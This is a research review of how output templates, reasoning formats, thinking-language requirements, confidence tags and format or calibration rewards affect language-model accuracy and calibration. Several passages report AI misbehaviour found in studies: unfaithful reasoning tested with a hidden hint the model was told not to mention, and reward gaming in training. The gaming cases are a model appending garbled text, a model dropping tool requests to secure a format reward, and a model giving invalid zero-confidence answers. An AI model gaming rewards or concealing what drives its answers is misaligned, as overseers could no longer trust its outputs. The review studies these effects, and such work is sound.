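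The template did not always stop Opus from skipping cases or making unsupported claims, although Ugare and Chandra describe it as a certificate that does. Their error analysis found that Opus sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, even though the template required a trace. It also guessed the behaviour of outside libraries from function names when it couldn't see their code. On one code question, it carefully traced five functions and identified a problem, but missed that later code already dealt with it, so its answer was detailed, confident and wrong. Given how the highlights affected human checkers, such an answer could be harder to reject than a short guess.

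### Why content can help where syntax does not

A template field that requires the definition of a function can make the model find information it did not have, which is then part of its input when it writes its conclusion. Braces and quotation marks add no information about the problem. In the 23 × 17 example, suppose the model has wrongly written 381. Putting 381 inside a JSON object doesn't correct the error, but a template that also requires 381 ÷ 17 gives the model a chance to notice that the result is about 22.4, not 23.

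If this explanation is right, a template should help when it requires useful work that the model would otherwise leave out. The results above mostly fit. Tags helped most on problems where models tended to overlook a condition, and typed steps helped on medical calculations but hardly at all on GSM8K. On the code questions, Sonnet took 17.6 steps when reasoning freely, compared with 10.8 for Opus, so it may already have been doing much of the work the template required. Ugare and Chandra likewise attribute Opus's gain to the template correcting the model's tendency to guess from function names.

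Meaningful fields are not enough to improve accuracy, though. Fan's prose instructions to describe and check the work made two weaker models less accurate. Those instructions were the same for every problem and may have added text but no useful work, whereas the templates that helped were specific to their tasks. Models also need the ability to follow a template and enough room to do so. Very small models, for example, failed to place tags.

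The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the better templates usually also led to more text or more exploration. The results with scrambled tags come closest to separating the effect of a template's content from the effect of extra processing, and they suggest that both contribute. A stronger test would compare a relevant template with an irrelevant one that takes the same number of tokens and steps.

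### Step fields and measures of faithfulness

Researchers also prescribe step formats to make reasoning easier to measure, but their findings may then apply only to reasoning in that format. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) checked this for their own method in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. In their main experiments, models had to write numbered steps, each with fields called "Subgoal", "Reasoning" and "Result".

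They measure how far a model depends on things other than its stated reasons. Another model first identifies which earlier steps logically support each step. Software then compares the original model's prediction of the step given all the earlier text with its prediction given only the supporting steps. If the rest of the text changes the prediction, the model has relied on something beyond the stated support. The unfaithfulness score is the share of the model's total dependence on earlier steps that comes from outside the stated support.

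To test the score, Liu and colleagues told the model that an expert agreed with its original answer and instructed it not to mention this. This hint should raise the score for the final answer. They ran the test with and without the step fields, using one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and one set of mathematics problems.

| | Score with step fields | Score without step fields |
|---|---|---|
| No secret hint | 3.1% | 9.2% |
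| Secret hint | 5.0% | 18.5% |

The hint raised the score by 1.9 points with the fields and by 9.3 points without them. Liu and colleagues conclude that their findings hold without the fields, which is true of the direction of this effect but not its size. The relationship between unfaithfulness and the model's uncertainty also differed at steps far from the answer, where it was slightly negative with the fields but stayed positive without them.

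Lower scores with the fields could mean that the format made the model rely more on its stated reasons, but the fields may also make the text easier to score. A "Result" line restates what later steps need, which makes those steps easier to predict from their stated support. The fields also mark where each step begins and ends, whereas another model had to divide up the free-form text. The two tests may not include exactly the same problems. The experiment therefore shows that scores with and without fields are not directly comparable, but it can't establish that step fields make reasoning more faithful.

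### Prescribing the language of the thinking

Developers may also require a model to think in the user's language so that the user can read its reasoning. This requirement adds no information about the problem and no further check, so the explanation above gives little reason to expect better answers. It may make answers worse, because most of the reasoning that models learn from is in English.

*When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models in 11 languages. Instructions alone often failed to make the models think in the requested language. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used the requested language in only 46.3% of its answers to AIME problems, and when the prompt asked for French it almost always thought in English. The researchers then started the model's thinking with a sentence, in the requested language,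 stating that it would think in that language. Compliance rose to 97.9%, but accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%.

Scores fell more on harder tasks. The same model lost 6.9 points on graduate-level science questions but gained 1.5 on grade-school mathematics. Skywork-OR1 32B, a stronger model, lost 15.2 points on AIME, 13.8 on the science questions and 3.5 on the grade-school mathematics. Formats such as JSON likewise did little harm on easy problems.

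The inserted sentence may have caused some of the loss in accuracy by making the model continue from an opening it would not have generated. To test whether training could avoid this, Qi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 examples of reasoning in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then used the requested language about 80% of the time for Japanese and nearly always for the other two, but its accuracy still fell. Training on 250 examples recovered little of the lost accuracy. A few hundred machine-translated examples may be too few to teach a model to reason well in a new language.

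Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, used much more training data and a better control. They trained two versions of a 3.35-billion-parameter model from the same base on the same problems. One learned to reason in the prompt's language, and the other learned only from English reasoning. On non-English prompts, the first version reasoned in the prompt's language in more than 93% of its answers on every benchmark. On five of the six benchmarks, it scored at most 2 or 3 points below the version trained on English reasoning.

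The exception was PolyMath, the hardest mathematics test, where accuracy fell from 18.6% to 11.1%. Forcing the language of another small model, Qwen3.5 4B, by inserting an opening phrase into its thinking lowered its PolyMath score from 39.8% to 27.6%. The drop with training was smaller in points but larger as a share of the original score (40% compared with 31%). The two models differ in too many ways to tell which method does less harm on hard mathematics. On easier tasks, the matched comparison is good evidence that training can remove most of the loss in accuracy.

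Even that comparison changes more than the language, because Mofakhami and colleagues machine-translated the reasoning into other languages, and a small error can invalidate a long mathematical argument. Some of the loss on PolyMath may therefore come from poorly translated examples rather than from thinking in another language.

Thinking in a local language does not necessarily help with local questions. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) took an 8-billion-parameter model with extensive Japanese training and trained it to think in Japanese. Its reasoning always contained Japanese, even when the question was in English. The new model was competitive with similar English-thinking models on most English benchmarks but did worse on several Japanese ones. On a test of everyday Japanese moral judgements, it scored 86.7%, compared with 88.3% for the model it started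 from. Jinnai suggests that the training data, mostly mathematics, coding and logic, weakened its social judgement.

The training also led the model to begin 84.8% of its reasoning texts with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem. The phrase appeared on every AIME problem but on only 31% of the problems in one coding test, and Jinnai attributes it to reinforcement learning on mathematics and science questions. A reader could easily mistake the Japanese phrase for a real check on whether the request was allowed.

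## Experiments that add or remove a confidence tag

A confidence tag can be as short as one number after the answer, so experimenters can remove it and leave the rest of the task almost unchanged. This is much harder with a template or a long schema.

### Removing the request

The most direct test is in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*. It covers 16 base and 14 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, most with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models worked on eight tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or picking the funny misspelling of a band's name. They answered by choosing one of the listed options and then giving a confidence score from 0 to 10. The researchers then repeated the tasks without asking for the score.

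The table gives accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. The base models received a long and a short version of the request.

| Models | Accuracy with the request | Accuracy without | Probability of the chosen answer with the request | Probability without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, long request | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.569 | 0.617 |
| Base, short request | 0.413 | 0.405 | 0.596 | 0.617 |
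| Instruction-tuned | 0.367 | 0.370 | 0.875 | 0.881 |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The request lowered the average probability that base models assigned to their answers by 4.8 points in the long version and 2.1 in the short one. The long version also slightly worsened the calibration of those probabilities, raising ECE from 0.122 to 0.140. In instruction-tuned models, no measure changed significantly.

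The short request is the better control because it adds little more than a question about the answer and the confidence score. The long one also explains the scale, forbids explanations and tells the model to pick the closest option if unsure, so removing it removes those instructions as well as the request for a score. The two versions differ by 2.7 points of probability, so the wording of the request mattered about as much as its presence.

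The test could have missed a small effect on accuracy. Dividing the differences by their t-statistics gives a standard error of about 1.7 points on the adjusted scale, so a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 3.5 points either way. That margin equals about 1.7 ordinary percentage points for questions with two options and 2.6 for questions with four. The test would probably have detected a loss as large as the 3.9 points that Lee and colleagues found when they requested a structured format, but it might have missed a loss of one or two points. Gains in some models could also have cancelled losses in others.

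The tag also had few opportunities to do harm in this design, because the models had to answer without any explanation and always gave the score after the answer. There was no written reasoning that the request could lengthen, shorten or redirect. Chatterjee's crossword experiments also removed a confidence request, but they used models with a thinking stage. Neither study tested a model that writes its reasoning in the visible reply and has been told beforehand to rate itself at the end.

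### Moving the request

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on that case. The researchers gave four models that have no thinking stage 1,000 factual questions from each of two datasets. The standard prompt asked the model to reason step by step, assess its confidence, and then give the answer with its confidence tag, all in one reply. In other versions, the model assessed its confidence in a second turn, rated its confidence after each of four steps, or listed four possible answers with a confidence for each. The table shows the share of correct answers.

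| Model and dataset | One reply | Second turn | After each step | Four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, TriviaQA | 71.8% | 70.9% | 73.4% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, NonambigQA | 51.7% | 51.1% | 52.4% | 50.4% |
| GLM-4 32B, TriviaQA | 81.4% | 78.3% | 79.8% | 76.4% |
| GLM-4 32B, NonambigQA | 64.0% | 59.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B, TriviaQA | 71.5% | 72.8% | 68.5% | 70.5% |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B, NonambigQA | 51.1% | 51.9% | 50.1% | 48.7% |
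| Qwen3 32B, TriviaQA | 71.1% | 71.3% | 71.1% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, NonambigQA | 51.1% | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.2% |

For three of the models, moving the confidence assessment to a second turn changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points. GLM-4 was 3.1 and 4.4 points more accurate when it assessed its confidence in the same reply, perhaps because the instruction led it to check its answer before giving it. Ratings after each step changed accuracy by −3.0 to +2.7 points, with no consistent direction. GLM-4 was 5.0 and 8.6 points less accurate when it listed four answers, but in that version the software picks the answer with the highest confidence, so a bad tag directly produces a wrong answer.

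Yoon and colleagues ran these versions to compare calibration. Every version asks for confidence somewhere, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of asking for confidence versus not asking. They suggest that the effect of a confidence request may vary between models, which an average over 30 models would hide.

### Whether earlier labels affect later ones

A model that tags every sentence of a long answer reads its earlier tags as it continues. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow each sentence with a score from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to be factually correct. In one test, Llama 3 8B scored a finished text sentence by sentence. It could normally see its earlier scores, but in a second condition the researchers hid them.

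Hiding the earlier scores made the later ones worse. In a version of the model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the correlation between scores and factual accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.43, and the calibration error rose from 2.5% to 4.4%. In a version trained on pairs of better and worse scores, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.52 and the error rose from 5.0% to 6.2%. The text was the same in both conditions, so the earlier scores affected only the later scores, not the facts the model stated.

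Zhang and colleagues suggest that an earlier score works as an anchor, letting the model judge the current sentence without reassessing everything before it. A simpler explanation is that the training text always included scores, so text without them was unfamiliar. The formula for the hidden condition also includes only the sentence just before the current one, so if the experiment followed it literally, the model lost context as well as scores. The paper's main text contradicts the results by citing this test as evidence that earlier scores do not affect the current one. A clearer test would be to replace an earlier score with a wrong one and check whether the next score shifts in the same direction.

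When the trained models tagged their own text as they wrote it, their answers were about as long and accurate as those of models without this reinforcement learning. However, the training reward included a small bonus for correct statements, which could have offset any harm from the tags.

### Whether earlier text affects the answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* that a model's earlier commitment can change its later answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave it a chance to change its mind in a second prompt that either showed its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Some prompts also included advice attributed to another, invented model with a stated accuracy.

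Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma changed hidden answers 85.0% of the time and visible ones 39.2% of the time. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer.

To test whether this was simple copying, the researchers gave the model an easier task, picking the even number out of two, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model corrected it 74.5% of the time. That rules out blind copying on questions the model can answer easily, but it may still rely on a visible answer when it is unsure. The effect also depended on whose answer it was. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time if it was visible and 31.3% if it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

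Kumaran and colleagues hid an answer rather than a confidence tag, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about tags. A tag of 95 beside a provisional answer might make a model less likely to revise it, but none of these studies tested that.

In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) kept a model's reasoning the same up to the end of its thinking stage, then added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could then think further before it answered or called a tool for help. Across nine open-weight models and two sets of questions, the sentence of doubt raised the share of tool calls by a median of 20.6 percentage points compared with the sentence of confidence. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

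The added sentence carried no information about whether the model was right, and most of the decisions it changed did not need changing. A good change would make the model call the tool on a question it fails alone, or answer directly when it can solve the question. A median of 42% of the changes met this standard, only 2 points more than with a random choice of questions. A statement of confidence in the reasoning can therefore change what a model does next even if it is baseless. Saxena and Upadhyay recorded only the decision and never ran the tool, so the effect on final accuracy is unknown. They also wrote the sentences themselves, and a model's own tag might match the question better.

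### Making the model reason about its confidence

Some prompts ask the model to justify its confidence as well as state it. In Yoon and colleagues' main experiments, models had to solve the question, assess their confidence step by step, and then choose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". Three of the six reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence. In a sample of 100 reasoning texts, only four contained any explicit discussion of it. The researchers therefore intervened when these models tried to end their thinking, replacing the end marker with a sentence announcing that the model would now assess its thinking, and letting it continue.

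They then took one of the forced models, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and removed parts of its thinking before it gave the answer and the tag.

| Thinking that remained | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
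| No assessment, alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

The forced assessment changed accuracy by half a point or less. The model had already worked out an answer by then, so the assessment could have improved accuracy only by leading the model to switch to a better one, which evidently seldom happened. The assessment also had little effect on the tag. Removing the alternatives the model had considered damaged calibration far more, although accuracy stayed the same. GPT-4.1 made these cuts and kept only the passages that supported the final answer, so the model rated its confidence after reading a one-sided case and, unsurprisingly, became overconfident.

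These results suggest that a good tag depends more on how the model works on the question than on whether it discusses its confidence. The comparison between types of model also supports this, since reasoning models were better calibrated than their counterparts without thinking in 33 of 36 comparisons. Qwen3 in thinking mode has the same figures as QwQ in all of these comparisons, probably because of a copying error. Counting the two models once gives 27 of 30.

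Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested the same distilled model on 270 questions and varied how long it reasoned before giving its answer and confidence. Whenever the model began to end its reasoning early, the software added "Wait" to make it continue.

| Questions | Thinking | Accuracy | AUROC of the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | none | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | about 220 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
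| Mathematics | none | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | about 220 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |

Thinking greatly improved the confidence tags on the factual questions but hardly changed the number of right answers. In mathematics it improved both. The request for confidence was the same throughout, so the thinking caused these gains, not the tag.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no ready-made estimate of its confidence and can only summarise the alternatives it has written down. To test this, they gave the reasoning to another model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict the answer and the confidence. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, its estimates separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the original model's, with an AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851. But the two models' estimates had a correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on individual answers. GPT-4o-mini may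 also have learned many of the facts in its own training. The results show that written reasoning contains much of the information needed for a good tag, but they don't rule out other sources within the model.

Yoon and colleagues also used "Wait" to make models keep thinking after they had finished, but this did not reliably improve calibration. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that reasoning before answering made models more confident in the option they chose, especially when it was wrong. In one example, confidence rose by about 10 percentage points even though the reasoning had not guided the choice.

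### What the tag measures

A model might report high confidence because its answer is probably right, or because it is ready to stand by the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Four models running without thinking, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in a separate step. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or reply that it didn't know. The models weren't told about this choice until after they had rated their confidence.

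The ratings predicted the decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The median AUROC was 0.13 higher for the decision when the models rated in words on a ten-level scale, and 0.20 higher when they used a number from 0 to 100. For the probability that the model assigned to its answer, the gap was only 0.018. That probability also predicted correctness better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

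Even a genuine estimate of correctness could produce such a gap. Suppose a model abstains whenever it puts its chance of being right below 70%. Its estimate then predicts every decision but not whether every answer is correct, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right is wrong 30% of the time. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that the answer's probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but predicted correctness barely better than chance. If the remainder had reflected evidence about correctness that the probability missed, it should have predicted both. In four reasoning models, ratings also predicted the decision better than correctness, including on very hard questions with free-form answers.

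The rating may not cause the decision. Kumaran proposes that both reflect an internal readiness to commit, and altering a direction linked to confidence inside Gemma 4 did change how often the model abstained. A written score can therefore follow a model's inclination to answer even if the model doesn't use the score to weigh the penalty for a wrong answer. This could explain why *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that stated confidence did not guide abstention when wrong answers were penalized.

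Models also become overconfident when they see that an answer is their own. In the experiment with city latitudes, Kumaran and colleagues compared the model's confidence, taken from its token probabilities, with the level the evidence justified. When the prompt gave no advice, confidence was almost exactly right if the first answer was hidden and 0.21 too high if it was visible. A confidence tag placed after the answer may therefore have the same bias.

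### The same answers with different tags

The form of the tag can change the reported confidence far more than it changes accuracy. Yoon and colleagues tested three forms with the distilled Qwen model on TriviaQA.

| Form of the tag | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten levels, each with a phrase and a range | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Ten levels, with a phrase only | 70.7% | 0.059 | 0.762 |
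| A number | 72.1% | 0.184 | 0.806 |

When the tag was a plain number, the calibration error was more than four times as high as with the first form, but the number separated right answers from wrong ones best. A comparison of two models can therefore give different results depending on the form of the tag and the measure used.

Multiple-choice questions create another problem because the options can reveal a model's mistake. Yoon and colleagues noticed that non-thinking models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it was missing, they tended to pick the closest option and state 85%. This gave them a good AUROC in some tests, but the same models would not have that clue on an open question.

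In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, adding a remark before the question also raised the average confidence stated by three base models. It rose from 8.43 out of 10 to 8.81 after praise, 8.61 after criticism and 8.65 after irrelevant remarks. The correlation between stated confidence and the answer's internal probability fell from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Telling the models to make the score reflect their internal probabilities had no significant effect.

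None of this has to change the answers, since the model writes its confidence rating after them. Gemma 4 31B is an extreme case. In Kumaran's experiment with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the four models answered between 29% and 49% correctly, but over 98% of Gemma's numerical ratings were 100, so they were no help in judging which answers to trust.

A badly calibrated tag can still be useful if it ranks answers well. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, the same study of 30 models sampled 16 replies to each question and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% with a simple majority, 75.3% when votes were weighted by a confidence level in words, and 78.3% when they were weighted by a score from 0 to 10. But the replies in the simple vote included no confidence tag, so some of the gain may come from the weighting and some from the model answering differently when asked for its confidence.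 An unweighted vote over the replies that included scores would have separated the two effects.

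## Training experiments: rewarding the required format or the confidence tag

A requirement learned in training is built into the model's weights, so it can affect the model's reasoning even on prompts that request no annotation. This makes it harder to remove than a confidence request in a prompt, which a developer can delete to restore the model's earlier behavior.

### How a format reward reaches the reasoning

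Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same problem, and software gives each one a reward. Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward often has one part for a correct answer and another for the required format. Both apply to the whole reply, including its reasoning.

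The effect depends on how the developer combines the two parts. Suppose a model writes four replies to 23 × 17, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The table shows each reply's reward minus the group average. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of these numbers but not their sign.

| Reply | No format reward | Reward of −1 for any bad format | Format bonus of 1 | Format bonus of 0.75 |
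|---|---|---|---|---|
| 391, right format | +0.50 | +1.25 | +1.00 | +0.88 |
| 391, wrong format | +0.50 | −0.75 | 0 | +0.13 |
| 381, right format | −0.50 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 381, wrong format | −0.50 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.88 |

With the penalty, training makes the badly formatted right answer less likely and the well-formatted wrong answer more likely. With a bonus of 1, training affects both equally. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) caps the format bonus at 0.75 so that the model cannot get a higher reward by following the template than by solving the problem.

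### Strict and loose formats

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two of these rewards by training base models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One reward counted only correctness, and the other gave −1 to any reply that did not put its final answer in a box. With the penalty, Llama 3.1 8B soon wrote much longer replies without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. With the correctness reward alone, its average score on six benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%.

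Qwen2.5 7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its chain of thought became much shorter. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a strict format reward discourages correct exploration. This explanation fits Llama's failure better than Qwen's, since a model that already follows the format should seldom be penalized.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that a format can also be too loose. They trained two base models, with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters, using a reward of 1 for correctness and 1 for format. On the smaller model, they compared a loose format, which required only tags around the reasoning, with a strict one, which also required tags around the answer and an immediate stop after them. With the loose format, replies grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, because the model added endless garbled text after its answer.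 The strict format prevented this, and they used it for all further training.

The two strict rewards are similar, although their values differ. Tang and colleagues give 0 to a reply that does not stop properly, even if its answer is right. The four replies in the table would then receive 2, 0, 1 and 0, each one more than under the penalty of −1. Training uses only differences from the group average, which are the same in both cases, so the harshness of the reward cannot explain why one strict format did harm and the other helped. The baselines also differ, since Zeng and colleagues compared a strict format with no format reward, while Tang and colleagues compared one with a loose format.

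Other developers have had to close similar loopholes. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) penalises any text after the closing tag, and *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) requires at least 100 characters in the reasoning section so that the model cannot earn the format reward with almost no reasoning. *FrameThinker* (2025) describes a model that can request particular frames of a long video before it answers a question. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model learned to stop requesting frames, because even a random guess was sure to earn the format reward, while a badly written request could earn nothing. The researchers dropped the format reward.

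### Templates in training

A template in the prompt can affect a base model even without a reward for following it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics problems with and without templates. The R1 template describes a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning and its answer in separate tags. It made Llama and DeepSeek models more likely to answer the question instead of continuing the text. Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, answering every time. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for two Qwen models. The Qwen template asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer.

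| Model | No template | Qwen template | R1 template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 33.1% | 24.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 38.2% | 26.5% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had already trained these models on questions followed directly by answers. If so, the template replaced a familiar input with an unfamiliar one.

Reinforcement learning largely removed the difference between templates. When trained on a suitable set of problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached about 40% with either template or with none. Its score with the R1 template rose by about 32 points, but about 25 of those points only brought it back to the model's original score without a template. Measuring progress only with the R1 template would therefore greatly overestimate what the model had learned.

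### Model strength and the purpose of the format

Model strength may explain part of the disagreement about format rewards. A weak base model often breaks the format even when its answer is right, so a strict reward penalizes many correct solutions. A stronger model writes more replies that are both correct and well formed, and training can reinforce those. However, Qwen2.5 7B got worse even though it could follow the format, and the results with templates suggest that familiarity also matters.

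The purpose of the format probably matters too. Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping answers easy to verify but otherwise leaving the model free. A rule about where to stop fits this advice because it keeps the model from burying its answer in useless text without restricting its reasoning. A box around the answer is less useful if the grader can find the answer without it. None of these experiments varied the strictness of the format and the size of the model together, so this explanation is untested.

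The larger model also needed to be taught less structure. Tang and colleagues had to add a hand-designed reward to make the 104-billion-parameter model structure its reasoning and check its work. The trillion-parameter model did both without that reward, and even wrote numbered step headings when the prompt asked it only to reason step by step. Its training still included a format reward for the outer tags.

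*Reason-RFT* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested a requirement closer to self-annotation. Models with 2 and 7 billion parameters had to identify the changes that turned one image of a scene into another. In some runs, the format reward also required a summary and a caption describing what the model saw. In models that had seen no worked examples of reasoning beforehand, requiring these sections raised accuracy by 0.9 to 2.6 points on scenes from unfamiliar viewpoints. On the familiar viewpoint, the larger model gained 2.6 points and the smaller model's accuracy did not change.

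When the models had first learned from worked examples, the extra sections lowered accuracy in every test, by less than a point for the larger model and by 2.6 to 4.2 points for the smaller one. Tan and colleagues suggest that the examples had already taught the models to describe the images. That explains why the sections did not help, but not why they made the smaller model less accurate. The gains are small enough that they might not recur in a second training run. Still, the pattern resembles the results with task-specific templates, which helped most when they required useful work the model would otherwise have skipped.

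A format reward can also have different effects at different stages of training. When Tan and colleagues trained a model without worked examples, it learned the format first, and its reasoning became shorter. Once it earned the full format reward, its accuracy rose quickly and its reasoning grew longer again. On a counting task, accuracy dropped sharply and recovered within the first 100 training steps, as the model switched from answering directly to writing out its reasoning. Results taken during the drop would have shown a large harm that was only temporary.

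### Rewarding a true confidence tag

All these rewards check only whether the required text is present. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also reward the confidence tag for being accurate. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), requires four tagged sections in this order: the reasoning, the answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The model earns a format reward for including all four in order. The rest of its reward is

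R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The part subtracted from c is the Brier score. With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong one earns 0 − 0.81 = −0.81. With a confidence of 0.1, the same wrong answer would cost only 0.01.

It might seem that a model could exploit this reward by giving deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of 0, which would make its calibration perfect. But suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. Its average reward is then

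p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals p, the answer's true chance of being right. That highest average is p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.36 with a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.27 with a confidence of 0.9. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns nothing.

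This does not work with every measure of calibration. The logarithmic score, for example, sets no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. If it replaced the Brier score, an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn less on average than a deliberately wrong one with a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues saw a model learn to do this in a guessing game with five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 and was never right, while the model trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic version did not fail this way, but its accuracy was 2.6 points lower. Rewarding only calibration reduced accuracy on those questions to zero.

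The proof shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but not that training will produce it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that, in an overconfident model, the changes that most improve accuracy partly oppose those that most improve calibration. Confident replies are right more often than hesitant ones, so making confident replies rarer corrects the overconfidence but lowers accuracy. Other changes can still improve both, and in Damani and colleagues' main run both parts of the reward rose steadily.

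### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on either HotpotQA or a set of 15,000 mathematics problems. HotpotQA questions require facts from two passages, and the researchers removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the 20,000 training examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correct answers and for tags around the reasoning and the answer. This training did not require the model to state its confidence, so software added a sentence afterwards to make it do so.

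| Training problems | Model | Accuracy on similar tasks | ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary training | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
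| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy on tasks like those in training. Its accuracy on those tasks was 0.2 to 0.9 points below that of ordinary training, and the gaps were similar on HotpotQA with two other models, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B. Each HotpotQA score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the tests could have missed a real loss of a point or two.

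The confidence tags also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. After ordinary training on HotpotQA, the model stated a confidence of 85% to 100% on every question, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. With RLCR, it was 0.69.

Calibration on unfamiliar tasks was better than after ordinary training but often still poor. On CommonsenseQA, a set of fairly easy multiple-choice questions, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA was right 91.3% of the time but had an ECE of 0.30. The ordinary model had an ECE of 0.09 because its constant high confidence happened to be close to its accuracy of 90.8%. RLCR's confidence scores still separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.50.

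### What the uncertainty analysis contributes

RLCR differs from ordinary training in its reward and in having the model write an analysis of uncertainty. After training models on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues added or removed the request for this analysis to separate the effects of the two differences.

| Training | Analysis requested | Accuracy | ECE | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 249 |
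| RLCR | no | 61.7% | 0.09 | 113 |
| Ordinary | yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 224 |
| Ordinary | no | 63.0% | 0.37 | 92 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, and it persisted when the model wrote no analysis. A requirement learned in training can therefore affect a model after the developer stops asking for the text. But the RLCR model had practised writing the analysis during training, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model would have learned without that practice.

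The analysis contains useful information, but the model may not use it to choose its confidence. Damani and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict whether an answer was right. Small classifiers did better with replies from the RLCR model, whose analysis they could read, than with replies from the ordinary model. Classifiers with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with replies from either model. The analysis may therefore mostly state reasons for doubt that a capable reader could find in the solution itself.

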